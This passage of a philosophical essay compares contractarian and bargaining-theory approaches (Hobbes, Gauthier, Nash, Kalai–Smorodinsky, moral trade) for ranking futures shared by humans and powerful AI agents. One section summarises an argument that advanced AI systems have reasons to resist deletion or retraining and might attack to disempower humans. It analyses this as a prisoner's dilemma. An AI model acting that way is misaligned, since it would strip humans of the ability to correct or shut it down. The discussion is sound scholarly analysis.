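Weidinger and colleagues ran five online experiments with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of very different quality, and earned a bonus for each tree in their own harvest. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would follow a principle of helping the worst-off members or one of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping members who already had good fields. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and a control group chose afterwards.

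| Study | Participants | Version | Odds of choosing to help the worst off, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the basic task | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times as high |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant difference |

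The figure for the first study is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, and the two largest studies suggest a smaller effect. The fifth study suggests that the wording of the principles matters. The principle "Collect trees for the players who are most disadvantaged" may prompt moral thoughts that a bar chart does not.

After the harvest, the experimenters gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst off would now earn more under the principle of maximising the harvest. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 per cent of the control group. Among participants who had chosen to maximise the harvest but would now earn more by switching, only 29 per cent of the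 veil group and 33 per cent of the control group kept theirs.

Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works by making people consider fairness, not just by making them cautious. In the first study, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. The harvest bonus was also at most £1.50, so participants had little reason to be cautious and far less to lose than someone choosing the society they will live in.

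Psychologists have also used the veil to study choices about life and death. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person in front of it. Participants in the veil group first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would want for themselves. They then judged the ordinary version of the case, and were more likely than a control group to approve of pushing. Huang and colleagues found similar shifts in a medical case, a choice between real charities and a policy for self-driving cars. They argue that neither practice with probabilities nor general perspective-taking explains the effect.

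In the self-driving car case, participants imagined a nine in ten chance of being one of the pedestrians whom the car would save by killing its passenger. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) describes a criticism by other psychologists that these odds simply invite participants to be selfish. But an equal chance of being any of the ten people gives a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian, and Harsanyi's observer is supposed to choose selfishly. In the critics' own experiment, which used even odds, participants also chose to save the larger number more often.

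Huang, Bernhard and colleagues later tested 414 people on a dilemma from the COVID-19 pandemic, then repeated the study with 1,276, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*. A hospital must give its last ventilator to either a 65-year-old who arrived first or a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Whoever gets it will live to 80. Imagining an even chance of being either patient made participants more willing to save the younger one. Older participants went from opposing this to favouring it.

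Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialist ethics, but a follower of maximin would often make the same choices in their cases. Saving the 25-year-old raises the average lifespan of the two patients from 52.5 to 72.5 years, but it also raises the shorter lifespan from 25 to 65. In the trolley case, someone dies either way, so maximin alone gives no answer. Its usual refinement, which breaks ties by looking at the next-worst position, favours saving the five. We therefore can't use cases like these to determine whether people behind a veil reason as Harsanyi or Rawls expected.

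Bruno and colleagues designed a better test, in which a self-driving car could follow a utilitarian rule, maximin or neither. They gave 239 Italian participants a thick veil like Rawls's, then a thin one like Harsanyi's, and finally told them who they were in the accident. The veil affected people's judgments, but its effect seemed to depend on the order in which they received the information. The order has no moral importance, so this is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer the right principle from people's choices.

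Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly consistent result would not show which principle is right. Harsanyi and Rawls were arguing about what it is rational to choose, and people can choose badly behind a veil. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues that biases about ambiguous risks influence both these choices and the moral intuitions we might use to check them. Experiments can, however, test whether people behind a veil come to agree. UniDistance, a Swiss university, describes a laboratory experiment by Michael Kurschilgen in which some participants had to state their moral views behind a veil before making decisions. They became less selfish, but those who cared most about equality and those who cared most about efficiency moved further apart.

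## Agreement from a state of nature

Behind a veil of ignorance, strong parties can't exploit their strength because they don't know they have it. Contractarians in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes remove the veil. Their parties know who they are, what they own and how strong they are, and each cares mainly about its own interests. They begin in a state of nature, without agreed rules or a government to enforce them, and accept an agreement only if it makes them better off. A party's disagreement point is what it gets without an agreement. In the four imagined futures, the disagreement point is Fallback, where humans have a welfare of 2 and powerful agents have 6.

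### Hobbes, Buchanan and Gauthier

Hobbes thought that without a government, people would attack one another for gain and out of fear that others would attack first. Everyone would therefore benefit from giving a single sovereign absolute power to keep the peace. He assumed that people are roughly equal in strength, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. Nobody is safe enough to do without an agreement, but its terms could still be bad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* entry points out, the argument may justify totalitarian government if the state of nature is bad enough.

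The economist James Buchanan dropped the assumption of equal strength in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). People in his state of nature divide their effort between producing goods, taking them from others and guarding them. Eventually nobody can gain by changing this division, and Buchanan called the result the natural distribution. Suppose Ann and Ben could produce 20 units of food together, but theft and guarding waste 8 of them, leaving Ann with 3 and Ben with 9. Both would gain from a truce that gave them 10 each. If Ben were a better thief and the natural distribution gave Ann 1 and him 12, he would refuse an equal split. Buchanan accepted that a very unequal contract might resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong and keeping slightly more than they could have defended alone.

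In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality itself from a bargain between self-interested people over the benefits of cooperation, and he proposed a formal rule for dividing those benefits. Unlike Buchanan, he did not let people enter the bargain with whatever they had seized.

### Prior rights and reasonable rejection

John Locke limited what the strong could demand by giving people rights before any contract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a constitution is legitimate only if people could have agreed to it from a position of equal right, without violating anyone's natural rights or duties. Robert Nozick developed a modern version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that people own themselves and whatever they have justly acquired, and that only a minimal state can avoid violating these rights. We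 can't apply his view to the four futures using welfare figures alone. He would see injustice in Concentrated if the powerful agents became so well off by theft, but not if they did so through voluntary trade.

People can bargain away their prior rights. Rawls objected that Locke's parties know their wealth, sex and social position, so those without property, and all women, might rationally give up their equal political rights to gain the benefits of political society. A small class of propertied men would then hold power in the resulting state.

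T. M. Scanlon defends a different kind of contract theory, usually called contractualism, in an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). It holds that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. Scanlon's parties want to justify their conduct to one another, so they can't defend a principle by pointing out how well they would do without an agreement. A human could object to Concentrated because it leaves humans at 3 when they could have had 8. The agents could reply that each of them would lose 90 in Shared. We must then judge which complaint is more reasonable.

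### A reason to comply

The best argument for the Hobbesian approach is that it gives every party a reason to comply. Gauthier asked what use a theory of morals could be unless its duties are "truly endorsed in each individual's reason" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*). If a utilitarian tells a powerful agent that it ought to give up some welfare because humans would gain more, an agent that doesn't care about humans has no reason to comply. A contractarian can point out that the agent itself will get 10 in Shared and only 6 without an agreement.

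Not every contract theorist thinks morality needs this. *Contractarian Constructivism* (1995) argues that moral requirements are the ones people would choose together under idealised conditions. On this view, the requirements apply even to someone whose own aims give them no reason to comply.

Gauthier also has to explain why a self-interested person would keep an agreement after making it. Ann does better by stealing from Ben whether or not he keeps the truce, and Ben is in the same position. In this prisoner's dilemma, both steal and end up worse off than if both had kept the truce. Gauthier's solution is for people to become disposed to keep agreements with others who have the same disposition. Such people can trust one another and gain from cooperation that cheats miss out on.

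The philosopher Jean Hampton raised a dilemma for Hobbes that also threatens this solution. Whether conflict in the state of nature comes from greed and fear or from rational calculation, its cause will still be there after people sign the contract. Gauthier's reply is most convincing when people deal with one another often and can tell who is trustworthy, and much less convincing for a party so strong that it could cheat once and never need anyone's cooperation again.

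### How the baseline decides the result

With Fallback as the disagreement point, Shared, Concentrated and Vast are all better for both humans and powerful agents. The newcomers in Vast have no say, because they don't exist without the agreement. If we change only what the agents would get without an agreement, and leave the humans' fallback at 2, different futures become acceptable:

| Agents' welfare without an agreement | Futures better for both groups |
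|---|---|
| 6 | Shared, Concentrated, Vast |
| 9 | Shared, Concentrated |
| 60 | Concentrated |
| More than 100 | None |

Shared is just as good for everyone in the third row as in the first, but the agents now refuse it because they would fall from 60 to 10. The humans' fallback matters in the same way. If the agents' fallback were 6 but humans could get 5 on their own, humans would refuse Concentrated and Vast, leaving only Shared. Choosing between several acceptable futures requires a further rule, but that rule cannot select a future that one side would refuse.

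Each party therefore has a reason to strengthen its own fallback and weaken the other's before bargaining begins. The agents could make Concentrated acceptable to humans by first reducing the humans' fallback from 5 to 2. Rawls described this kind of result as "to each according to his threat advantage".

### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier tried to prevent this with a proviso adapted from Locke, which bars people from bettering their own position by worsening someone else's. He counted someone as made worse off if they did worse than they would have done in the other party's absence. He thought people would not willingly keep an agreement that rewarded past coercion. In one of his examples, masters offer to free their slaves if the slaves agree to keep serving them voluntarily. Everyone seems to gain, because nobody has to pay for whips and guards. But once the slaves are free, they have no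 reason to keep serving.

To test the proviso, suppose that humans would have 5 and the agents 6 if they left each other alone. There are two ways the agents might raise their own figure to 60:

- They seize the humans' power stations, which reduces the humans to 2. The proviso requires the parties to bargain as if this had not happened, from 5 and 6, so Shared is the only future both would accept.
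- They build their own power stations on asteroids that humans have never used. Nobody is worse off, so the agents may bargain from 60. They refuse Shared and Vast, and humans refuse Concentrated, so no agreement is possible.

The proviso removes advantages that come from coercion, but leaves those from greater ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same criticism, noting that inequality in natural talents could bring back domination even if everyone bargained from a fair start. The proviso also doesn't require the agents to help humans who would be struggling even in the agents' absence.

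A contractarian also needs to explain why a strong party would accept the proviso. Gauthier's reason is that the weak won't otherwise comply willingly, but this matters only to a party that needs their willing cooperation. If we impose the proviso because coercion is unfair, we assume a moral rule that the agreement was supposed to produce.

### Those with nothing to offer

Self-interest gives people a reason to bargain only with those who can benefit or threaten them. The resulting contract seems to leave out animals and people with very severe disabilities. The philosopher Eva Kittay adds that such a contract will tend to give too little weight to the needs of those who care for dependent people.

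Contractarians have several replies. Lawrence Becker argues that most disabled people can contribute to society, or could with suitable support, so others benefit from including them. For the rest, he proposes a social insurance scheme that provides a dignified standard of care to anyone who needs it. This would appeal to people who don't know whether they will need care. But Hobbesian parties know their present condition, so healthy people would have little reason to pay the same premiums as people who are already disabled. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that people who depend on others can contribute by building trust, which makes agreements easier to enforce for everyone.

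Andrew Cohen suggests that animals could gain protection through agreements between people. Suppose Bob will cooperate with Jane only if she agrees that his dog, Rosko, has moral standing of his own. If Jane agrees and then hurts Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob. This protects Rosko because Bob is fond of him and has something to offer Jane. A stray dog that nobody cares about gets no such protection, even if it can suffer just as much.

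Future people cannot help or threaten anyone alive now. Gauthier replied that generations overlap. Young people work alongside older ones and later support them, so the old need their cooperation. The young will in turn need the cooperation of people born after them, and the chain of agreements continues indefinitely. If one generation used up everything it inherited, its children could refuse to support it in old age.

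This is a good reply when damage appears within a lifetime or two, but not when one generation saves money by burying waste that will leak three hundred years later. That generation's children and grandchildren lose nothing, so they have no self-interested reason to demand different terms. By the time anyone suffers, everyone who could have bargained with the people responsible is dead. The proviso offers little protection either, because the victims would probably never have existed without the people who buried the waste.

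A second reply is to appoint trustees to bargain for future people. But the trustees could not offer or threaten anything, so the other parties would listen only if they already cared about their descendants or thought they owed their descendants something. We would also have to decide whom the trustees represent. If they represent the trillion possible newcomers in Vast, and count non-existence as 0, Vast is better for their clients than no agreement, while Shared and Concentrated are neither better nor worse for them. The trustees would then have a reason to ask for Vast, but they could not make the humans and agents choose it.

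### Humans and AI systems in a state of nature

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use similar reasoning to ask how humans and advanced AI systems could avoid a catastrophic conflict. They consider AI systems that are about as capable as humans, can make long-term plans and have goals humans don't share. The law treats such a system as its developer's property, so the developer may delete or retrain it. The system therefore has a reason to resist, and humans have a reason to stop it before it does. Salib and Goldstein call this a state of nature because the AI has no legal protection.

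In their model, humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. Attacks by humans include shutting an AI down or retraining it, and a successful attack by either side permanently disempowers the other. Each cell gives the AIs' payoff first and the humans' payoff second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

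This is a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

Basic protections, such as a right against deletion, might help in some cases. Humans could still make the AIs work for human goals, but would treat them less harshly. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the AIs get 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 they would get by attacking, and humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But this result is fragile, because if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. The AIs might also doubt that humans would continue to respect protections that cost them money.

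Salib and Goldstein instead propose that AIs should have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because there might be no courts left to enforce it after an attack. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. If each side gains 3 from every exchange, 1,667 exchanges bring each of them 5,001, which is more than it could get by attacking. The game then becomes:

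| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs trade | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, but still does best by attacking if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and think legal rights could help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate. But cooperation is safe only if trade is worth a good deal more than 5,000. A side that thinks the other is equally likely to attack or trade expects 3,000 from attacking, so trading is better only if successful trade is worth more than 6,000.

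The model also doesn't discount later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting them would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. With their figures, that is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, so attacking is better. A 0.1 per cent chance that trade will break down after each exchange has the same effect. Larger gains from trade would solve this problem, so we need to know how much humans could offer.

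Salib and Goldstein think humans could have a lot to offer even if AIs became better at every task. They imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and is short of computing power. It could maintain its own servers more efficiently than humans can, but would still pay humans to do it, because maintenance would use computing time it could spend finding primes. If energy were the scarce resource instead, the AI would have a strong incentive to take it and let humans starve. An AI powerful enough to defeat humans with almost no losses or risk would have much less reason to keep the peace.

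Another objection is that AIs could use their new rights to acquire wealth and weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that, in their model, conflict with moderately powerful systems would start immediately without these rights, so granting them at worst delays it. They would also attach duties to the rights, and think that rights to privacy, self-improvement and unrestricted copying would probably make humans less safe. The reply depends heavily on the first table being accurate. If the two sides would have left each other alone anyway, giving one of them the means to become stronger could create a new danger.

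A peaceful agreement could also be very unequal. In another of their examples, a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each would expect 40 per cent from fighting, so neither would accept less. If the AIs had a 90 per cent chance of winning, they would expect 72 per cent and humans 8 per cent. A settlement that left humans with 10 per cent would then be better for both sides than war.

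### Is the theory impartial?

Agreement from a state of nature violates anonymity. Suppose Ann would have 2 and Ben 6 without an agreement. Both would accept 3 for Ann and 7 for Ben, but Ben would refuse 7 for Ann and 3 for himself, although the welfare levels are the same. A contractarian can reply that the rule doesn't favour Ben by name, since Ann would get the same advantage if she had his fallback. But that is a very weak kind of impartiality, and a rule that gave everything to the strongest party would also satisfy it.

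The theory also gives only a partial ranking of futures. It separates futures that both parties would accept from those that at least one would refuse, but it doesn't determine which of two unacceptable futures is worse. It also ignores harm to anyone outside the agreement, however many there are.

Someone who ranks futures by another criterion can still use the theory to ask which futures are likely to last. For example, maximin ranks Shared above Concentrated no matter how much the agents could get on their own. But if the agents could get 60 that way, they would keep to Shared only if they cared about humans, accepted a moral duty to them or had no way to leave.

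## Bargaining solutions

Mutual advantage alone doesn't determine which of Shared, Concentrated and Vast humans and powerful agents should choose over Fallback. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, offers rules for making the choice. To serve as a criterion for ranking futures, such a rule must be read as a good arbitrator's recommendation rather than as a prediction of what negotiators will agree on. Kıbrıs (2008) draws this distinction in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*.

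A bargaining problem consists of a disagreement point and a feasible set, which contains every combination of payoffs the parties could reach by agreeing. The feasible set normally includes lotteries. A couple who could agree to go to the park or to the cinema could also agree to toss a coin, and each would value the toss by its expected utility. Two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point must have the same solution, however different they are in other ways. Critics object to this for much the same reasons they object to welfarism.

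### Nash's product rule

The mathematician John Nash founded the subject. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences. He assumed four conditions, which now usually have these names:

- Pareto optimality: the parties never settle for an agreement if another would be better for one of them and worse for neither.
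- Symmetry: if the two parties' positions are interchangeable, they get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility scale does not change the agreement.
- Contraction independence: if some agreements become unavailable, but the chosen one does not, the parties still choose it.

Only one rule satisfies all four. The parties should choose the agreement that maximises

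(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where each u is a party's utility from the agreement and each d is its utility at the disagreement point. The proof is short:

1. Measure each party's utility from its disagreement point, and choose units so that the agreement with the greatest product is (1, 1). Scale invariance allows this.
2. No feasible agreement can now have a sum above 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1.
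3. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set in which no sum exceeds 2. In the larger set, Pareto optimality and symmetry select (1, 1).
4. Cutting the larger set back to the real one leaves (1, 1) available, so by contraction independence it is still the solution.

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap possessions. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a larger sum but a smaller product, 56.

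Some evidence also supports the Nash solution as a prediction of what bargainers will agree to. Economists have shown that if two people take turns making offers, and each can reject an offer and make another, the outcome of rational play approaches the Nash solution as the players become more patient. This result does not give a reason to think the solution is fair.

### Doing without comparisons between people

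Bill's and Jack's units need not measure the same amount of welfare, because the rule only compares each party's gain with other gains the same party might have had. Giving Jack the ball raises his gain by a quarter and lowers Bill's by a seventh. If we multiplied all of Bill's figures by ten, those fractions would stay the same, the two products would become 600 and 560, and Jack would still get the ball. Not needing a common unit is a considerable advantage when one party is human and the other is a very different kind of mind.

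A drawback of the Nash bargaining solution is that it can't take account of who needs something more. Suppose Ann has a broken leg, Ben has a mild headache, and they will get ten doses of painkiller if they can agree how to divide them. Each dose does Ann 100 units of good and Ben 1. An arbitrator applying the Nash solution would have to give them five doses each, even knowing about Ann's leg, because multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant doesn't change the division.

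The Nash solution has the awkward feature that a party can get less because it is more averse to risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union negotiates with a country that wants to join over the tariff it may charge on European goods in the meantime. Both sides prefer any tariff to no agreement. If neither is averse to risk, the Nash solution is a tariff halfway between the two sides' preferred tariffs. If the country becomes more cautious, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, its share falls from a half to a third.

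The same arithmetic would give a cautious poor person about $33 of $100 split with a rich person who is not cautious. This makes sense as a prediction, because she can't risk losing the deal, but it is hard to accept as a recommendation, since poverty often makes people cautious. The method also gives both sides a reason to pretend to be bolder than they are.

### Two rival solutions

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept Nash's first three conditions but replaced contraction independence. An example shows why. Ann and Ben get nothing if they disagree. They can give Ann 100, give Ben 100, take 75 each, or hold a lottery over these options. The Nash solution is 75 each. Then a new option appears, with 100 for Ann and 70 for Ben. For any amount Ann gets, the most Ben could get is now at least as high as before. But the product of their gains is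 7,000 under the new option, compared with 5,625 under equal shares, so the Nash solution moves to the new option and Ben gets 5 less.

Kalai and Smorodinsky required individual monotonicity, meaning that a party never loses from new options that leave the other parties' highest possible payoffs unchanged. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get from any agreement acceptable to everyone. In the example, Ann and Ben would choose a lottery worth about 77 to each.

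The egalitarian solution (Kalai 1977, *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*) gives all parties the largest possible equal gains. It satisfies strong monotonicity, which means no party loses from new options of any kind. Equal gains make sense only if we can compare gains between parties, so the solution violates scale invariance.

| Solution | What the parties get | Condition dropped | Condition added |
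|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Greatest product of gains | None | None |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of their largest possible gains | Contraction independence | Individual monotonicity |
| Egalitarian | Equal gains | Scale invariance | Strong monotonicity |

Even if comparisons between people are allowed, the egalitarian solution gives Ann, with her broken leg, only about a tenth of a dose and Ben the rest, because that does her as much good as almost ten doses do him. The rule equalises people's gains from the agreement, not how well off they end up. An arbitrator who wants to help the worse-off person needs maximin or a similar rule.

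### Choosing the parties

To apply these solutions to the four futures, we have to decide who is bargaining. Suppose humans form one bloc and powerful agents another, and each bloc's payoff is the welfare of one of its members. In the last column of this table, every human and agent is a separate party instead. There are ten humans for each agent, so that column multiplies the gains of ten humans and one agent.

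| Future | Gain per human | Gain per agent | Product for two blocs | Product for ten humans and one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 6 | 4 | 24 | About 242 million |
| Concentrated | 1 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Vast | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2,048 |

Concentrated ranks first if there are two blocs and last if everyone bargains separately, although nobody's welfare differs between the two cases. Its enormous gain for agents counts once in both cases, but its small gain for humans counts once when they bargain as a bloc and ten times when they bargain separately.

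If the parties can choose a lottery between Shared and Concentrated, the solutions are less extreme. If Shared has probability p, each human's expected gain is 1 + 5p and each agent's is 94 − 90p. The Nash solution for two blocs maximises (1 + 5p)(94 − 90p), which gives p ≈ 0.42. Counting each person separately raises the first bracket to the tenth power.

| Solution | Chance of Shared | Expected welfare of a human | Expected welfare of an agent |
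|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, two blocs | 42% | 5.1 | 62.0 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 47% | 5.3 | 58.1 |
| Nash, each person a party | 93% | 7.7 | 16.2 |
| Egalitarian | 98% | 7.9 | 11.9 |

Whether we treat the parties as two blocs or as 11 billion persons matters more here than whether we use Nash's rule or Kalai and Smorodinsky's. If we drop Nash's symmetry condition, his other conditions allow a weighted rule in which each party's gain is raised to an exponent that represents its bargaining power. Counting persons is the same as giving the human bloc a weight of ten elevenths, while treating the blocs as equals gives it a weight of one half. The axioms guarantee equal treatment between parties but don't determine who the parties are, so we make much of the moral judgment before we apply them.

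Humans and agents could just as easily be grouped in other ways. If humans negotiated as ten nations and the agents as a single company, the Nash solution would again give Shared a 93 per cent chance. If humans negotiated as one bloc and the agents as ten companies, it would give Concentrated for certain. Making each individual a party seems the most impartial choice, and it removes the incentive to split into more organisations, though not the incentive to create more individuals.

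The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions don't have this problem. When all members of a group have the same prospects, dividing them into more parties adds no new fraction or gain to equalise. But this also means that a group's size has no effect, so a single agent would have as much influence as all 10 billion humans. Another weakness of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is that it depends on agreements nobody would choose. If we add a future in which humans stay at 2 and agents get 116, the chance of Shared falls from 47 to 42 per cent, only because the agents' largest possible gain has risen. Adding this future doesn't change the Nash solution.

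None of these bargains so far includes the trillion newcomers in Vast. If even one of them is a party and non-existence counts as 0, the product of the parties' gains is 0 for every future except Vast. Allowing lotteries over futures softens this result if the newcomers count as a single third bloc. The Nash solution is then roughly a 50 per cent chance of Vast, 38 per cent of Concentrated and 11 per cent of Shared. If each newcomer is a separate party, the Nash solution is Vast for certain.

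### Veto rights behind a veil

Multiplying people's payoffs can also be justified without bargaining. Michaeli (2012), in *On Measuring Welfare ‘Behind a Veil of Ignorance’*, imagines that each member of a society will receive an income drawn at random from some distribution. All dislike risk, some much more than others, and none would accept any chance of being left with nothing. Each compares the distribution with a guaranteed income.

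If every member can veto acceptance, society accepts the distribution only when all of them prefer it to the guaranteed income. If they can veto rejection instead, one member who prefers the distribution is enough to prevent its rejection. For example, everyone prefers a distribution with equal numbers of people at 10 and at 40 to a guaranteed 10, but the most cautious members would choose any higher guaranteed income over it. Even the boldest would choose a guaranteed 20, which is the geometric mean of 10 and 40 (the square root of their product).

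Michaeli proves that these results hold generally. The veto on acceptance ranks distributions by their lowest income, as maximin does, and the veto on rejection ranks them by their geometric mean. These rankings can differ. For example, incomes of 15 and 20 have a higher minimum than incomes of 10 and 40, but a lower geometric mean (17.3 compared with 20).

For a fixed population, the geometric mean gives the same ranking as the product, so it matches the person-by-person Nash rule when everyone's disagreement point is 0. Applied to welfare instead of income, it ranks Shared first among the four futures, as maximin does. But the geometric mean doesn't work for futures that contain lives below 0, and a single life at exactly 0 makes the mean 0 however well off everyone else is.

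The case for maximin is also more robust than the case for the geometric mean. In the published version of *On Measuring Welfare ‘Behind a Veil of Ignorance’* (2020), Michaeli shows that the case for maximin still holds if society includes people with every degree of risk aversion. The case for the geometric mean depends on assumptions that rule out anyone bolder than a person with logarithmic utility, because rejection of a gamble is unanimous only once the boldest member rejects it. Someone whose utility is the square root of income would prefer the gamble between 10 and 40 to any guaranteed income below 22.5, so admitting that person raises the threshold from 20 to 22.5.

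### Bargains between moral views

The parties to a bargain may differ in their moral views as well as their interests. Toby Ord's 2015 article *Moral Trade* discusses exchanges that both sides regard as moral improvements, even though neither has to change their mind about what is good. For example, someone who cares mainly about animals might donate to poverty relief if someone who cares mainly about poverty gives up meat.

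Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers what such trade could achieve in the long run. They imagine that most people hold fairly common-sense moral views and a small minority accept the total view. The majority could turn the Milky Way into what they consider a utopia, and the minority could settle all the other galaxies within reach. Each side would get a future nearly as good as possible by its own standards. This depends on the majority seeing little value in a second galaxy. The minority would also have to offer something in return, which could be difficult if the majority already had almost everything it wanted.

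MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that even a very advanced society will still have several reasons to trade. Groups may value different kinds of star system, or care more about places near home. Some will want resources sooner than others do, or be more willing to take risks. Advanced AI could also make trade easier by negotiating at almost no cost and by enabling contracts that nobody can break.

Groups with different values can sometimes do better by pooling their resources than by using them separately. Suppose one group cares only about bliss, another cares mainly about wisdom, and each controls half of the resources. They could pool these to create people who are both very blissful and very wise. If this compromise achieves 80 per cent of the greatest possible value on each view, both groups do better than the 50 per cent they would each get by using their half separately. If it achieves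 only 40 per cent, they should not pool their resources.

The second case may be the more common one when both groups think value grows in proportion to resources and each wants those resources used in one very specific way. Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. For example, two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

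Moral trade could also help those who can't take part in the bargaining. People who accept the total view might bargain on behalf of the newcomers in Vast, and a minority who care about digital minds might pay everyone else to treat those minds well. But what the newcomers get depends on how much power their supporters have. If a few people control most resources, the supporters may have no power. Majority rule can also block a trade, because a majority may ban something that it values little but a minority values greatly.

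MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people don't yet know what they would value after long reflection, so they are behind something like a veil of ignorance. People may agree more readily on a fair way to settle their differences now than they would once they knew which side they were on.

A person who is unsure which moral theory is correct could apply the same methods to her own decisions. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt treat each theory as a party to a bargain. Suppose she has $100 to spend, she is 90 per cent confident in one theory and 10 per cent in another, and each theory values spending only on its own cause. If each theory's bargaining power matches her confidence in it, the Nash solution is $90 for the first cause and $10 for the second.

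The main alternative is to maximise expected moral value. This would give all $100 to the second cause if its theory assigned more than nine times as much value to each dollar as the other theory did, assuming we could compare the two theories' units. Scale invariance removes the need for this comparison and prevents an unlikely theory from determining the decision just because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. Weighting theories by our confidence in them also deals with the problem of choosing the parties, since splitting a theory into two equal versions gives each half the original weight.

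Greaves and Cotton-Barratt nevertheless tentatively prefer maximising expected moral value. One difficulty for bargaining is that moral theories have no natural disagreement point. Another is that the result depends on how many decisions the bargain covers. If a person settles each decision separately, she can't trade a loss on an issue that is minor according to one theory for a gain on an issue that is vital according to the same theory. To get the full benefit of bargaining, she would have to bargain over all the decisions in her life at once.

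### Threats

Nash's first model assumed that neither party could affect the other's welfare without consent, which ruled out threats. Real parties can often threaten each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each control 50 units of resources, want to use them for different causes, and have nothing to trade. Alice commits to spending 5 units on mistreating animals unless Bob agrees to a deal. Carrying out the threat would leave her with 45 units, but Bob cares so much about animals that he would find it as bad as losing 45 of his own 50.

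The new disagreement point is (45, 5), and the Nash solution is 70 for Alice and 30 for Bob. No animal suffers, but Bob loses 20 units that he would have spent on his cause. With the four futures, if the agents could credibly threaten to reduce the humans' fallback from 2 to 1, the chance of Shared under the two-bloc Nash solution would fall from 42 to 32 per cent. Anyone who uses the rule as a moral criterion therefore needs something like Gauthier's proviso to exclude baselines that come from threats.

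If someone carries out a threat, the damage can be much greater. In a footnote to their essay in the collection *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that executed threats use up 1 per cent of all resources. If good and bad things weigh equally, the future loses only about 2 per cent of its value. If bad things weigh a hundred times as much, the future is worse than nothing, since 99 units of good can't offset 100 of bad. Anyone who gives extra weight to suffering therefore has reason to be wary of a world in which many powerful groups bargain, even if most bargains go well.

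People with good values may be the least willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to less scrupulous people. Laws against extortion would help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that it would be easy to define which threats to forbid. Existing law treats a threat of violence as a crime, but doesn't forbid every threat to do something lawful that another person would hate. The groups that benefit from threats would also have to accept the ban, and they may demand something in return.

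## Freedom as the measure of how well people fare

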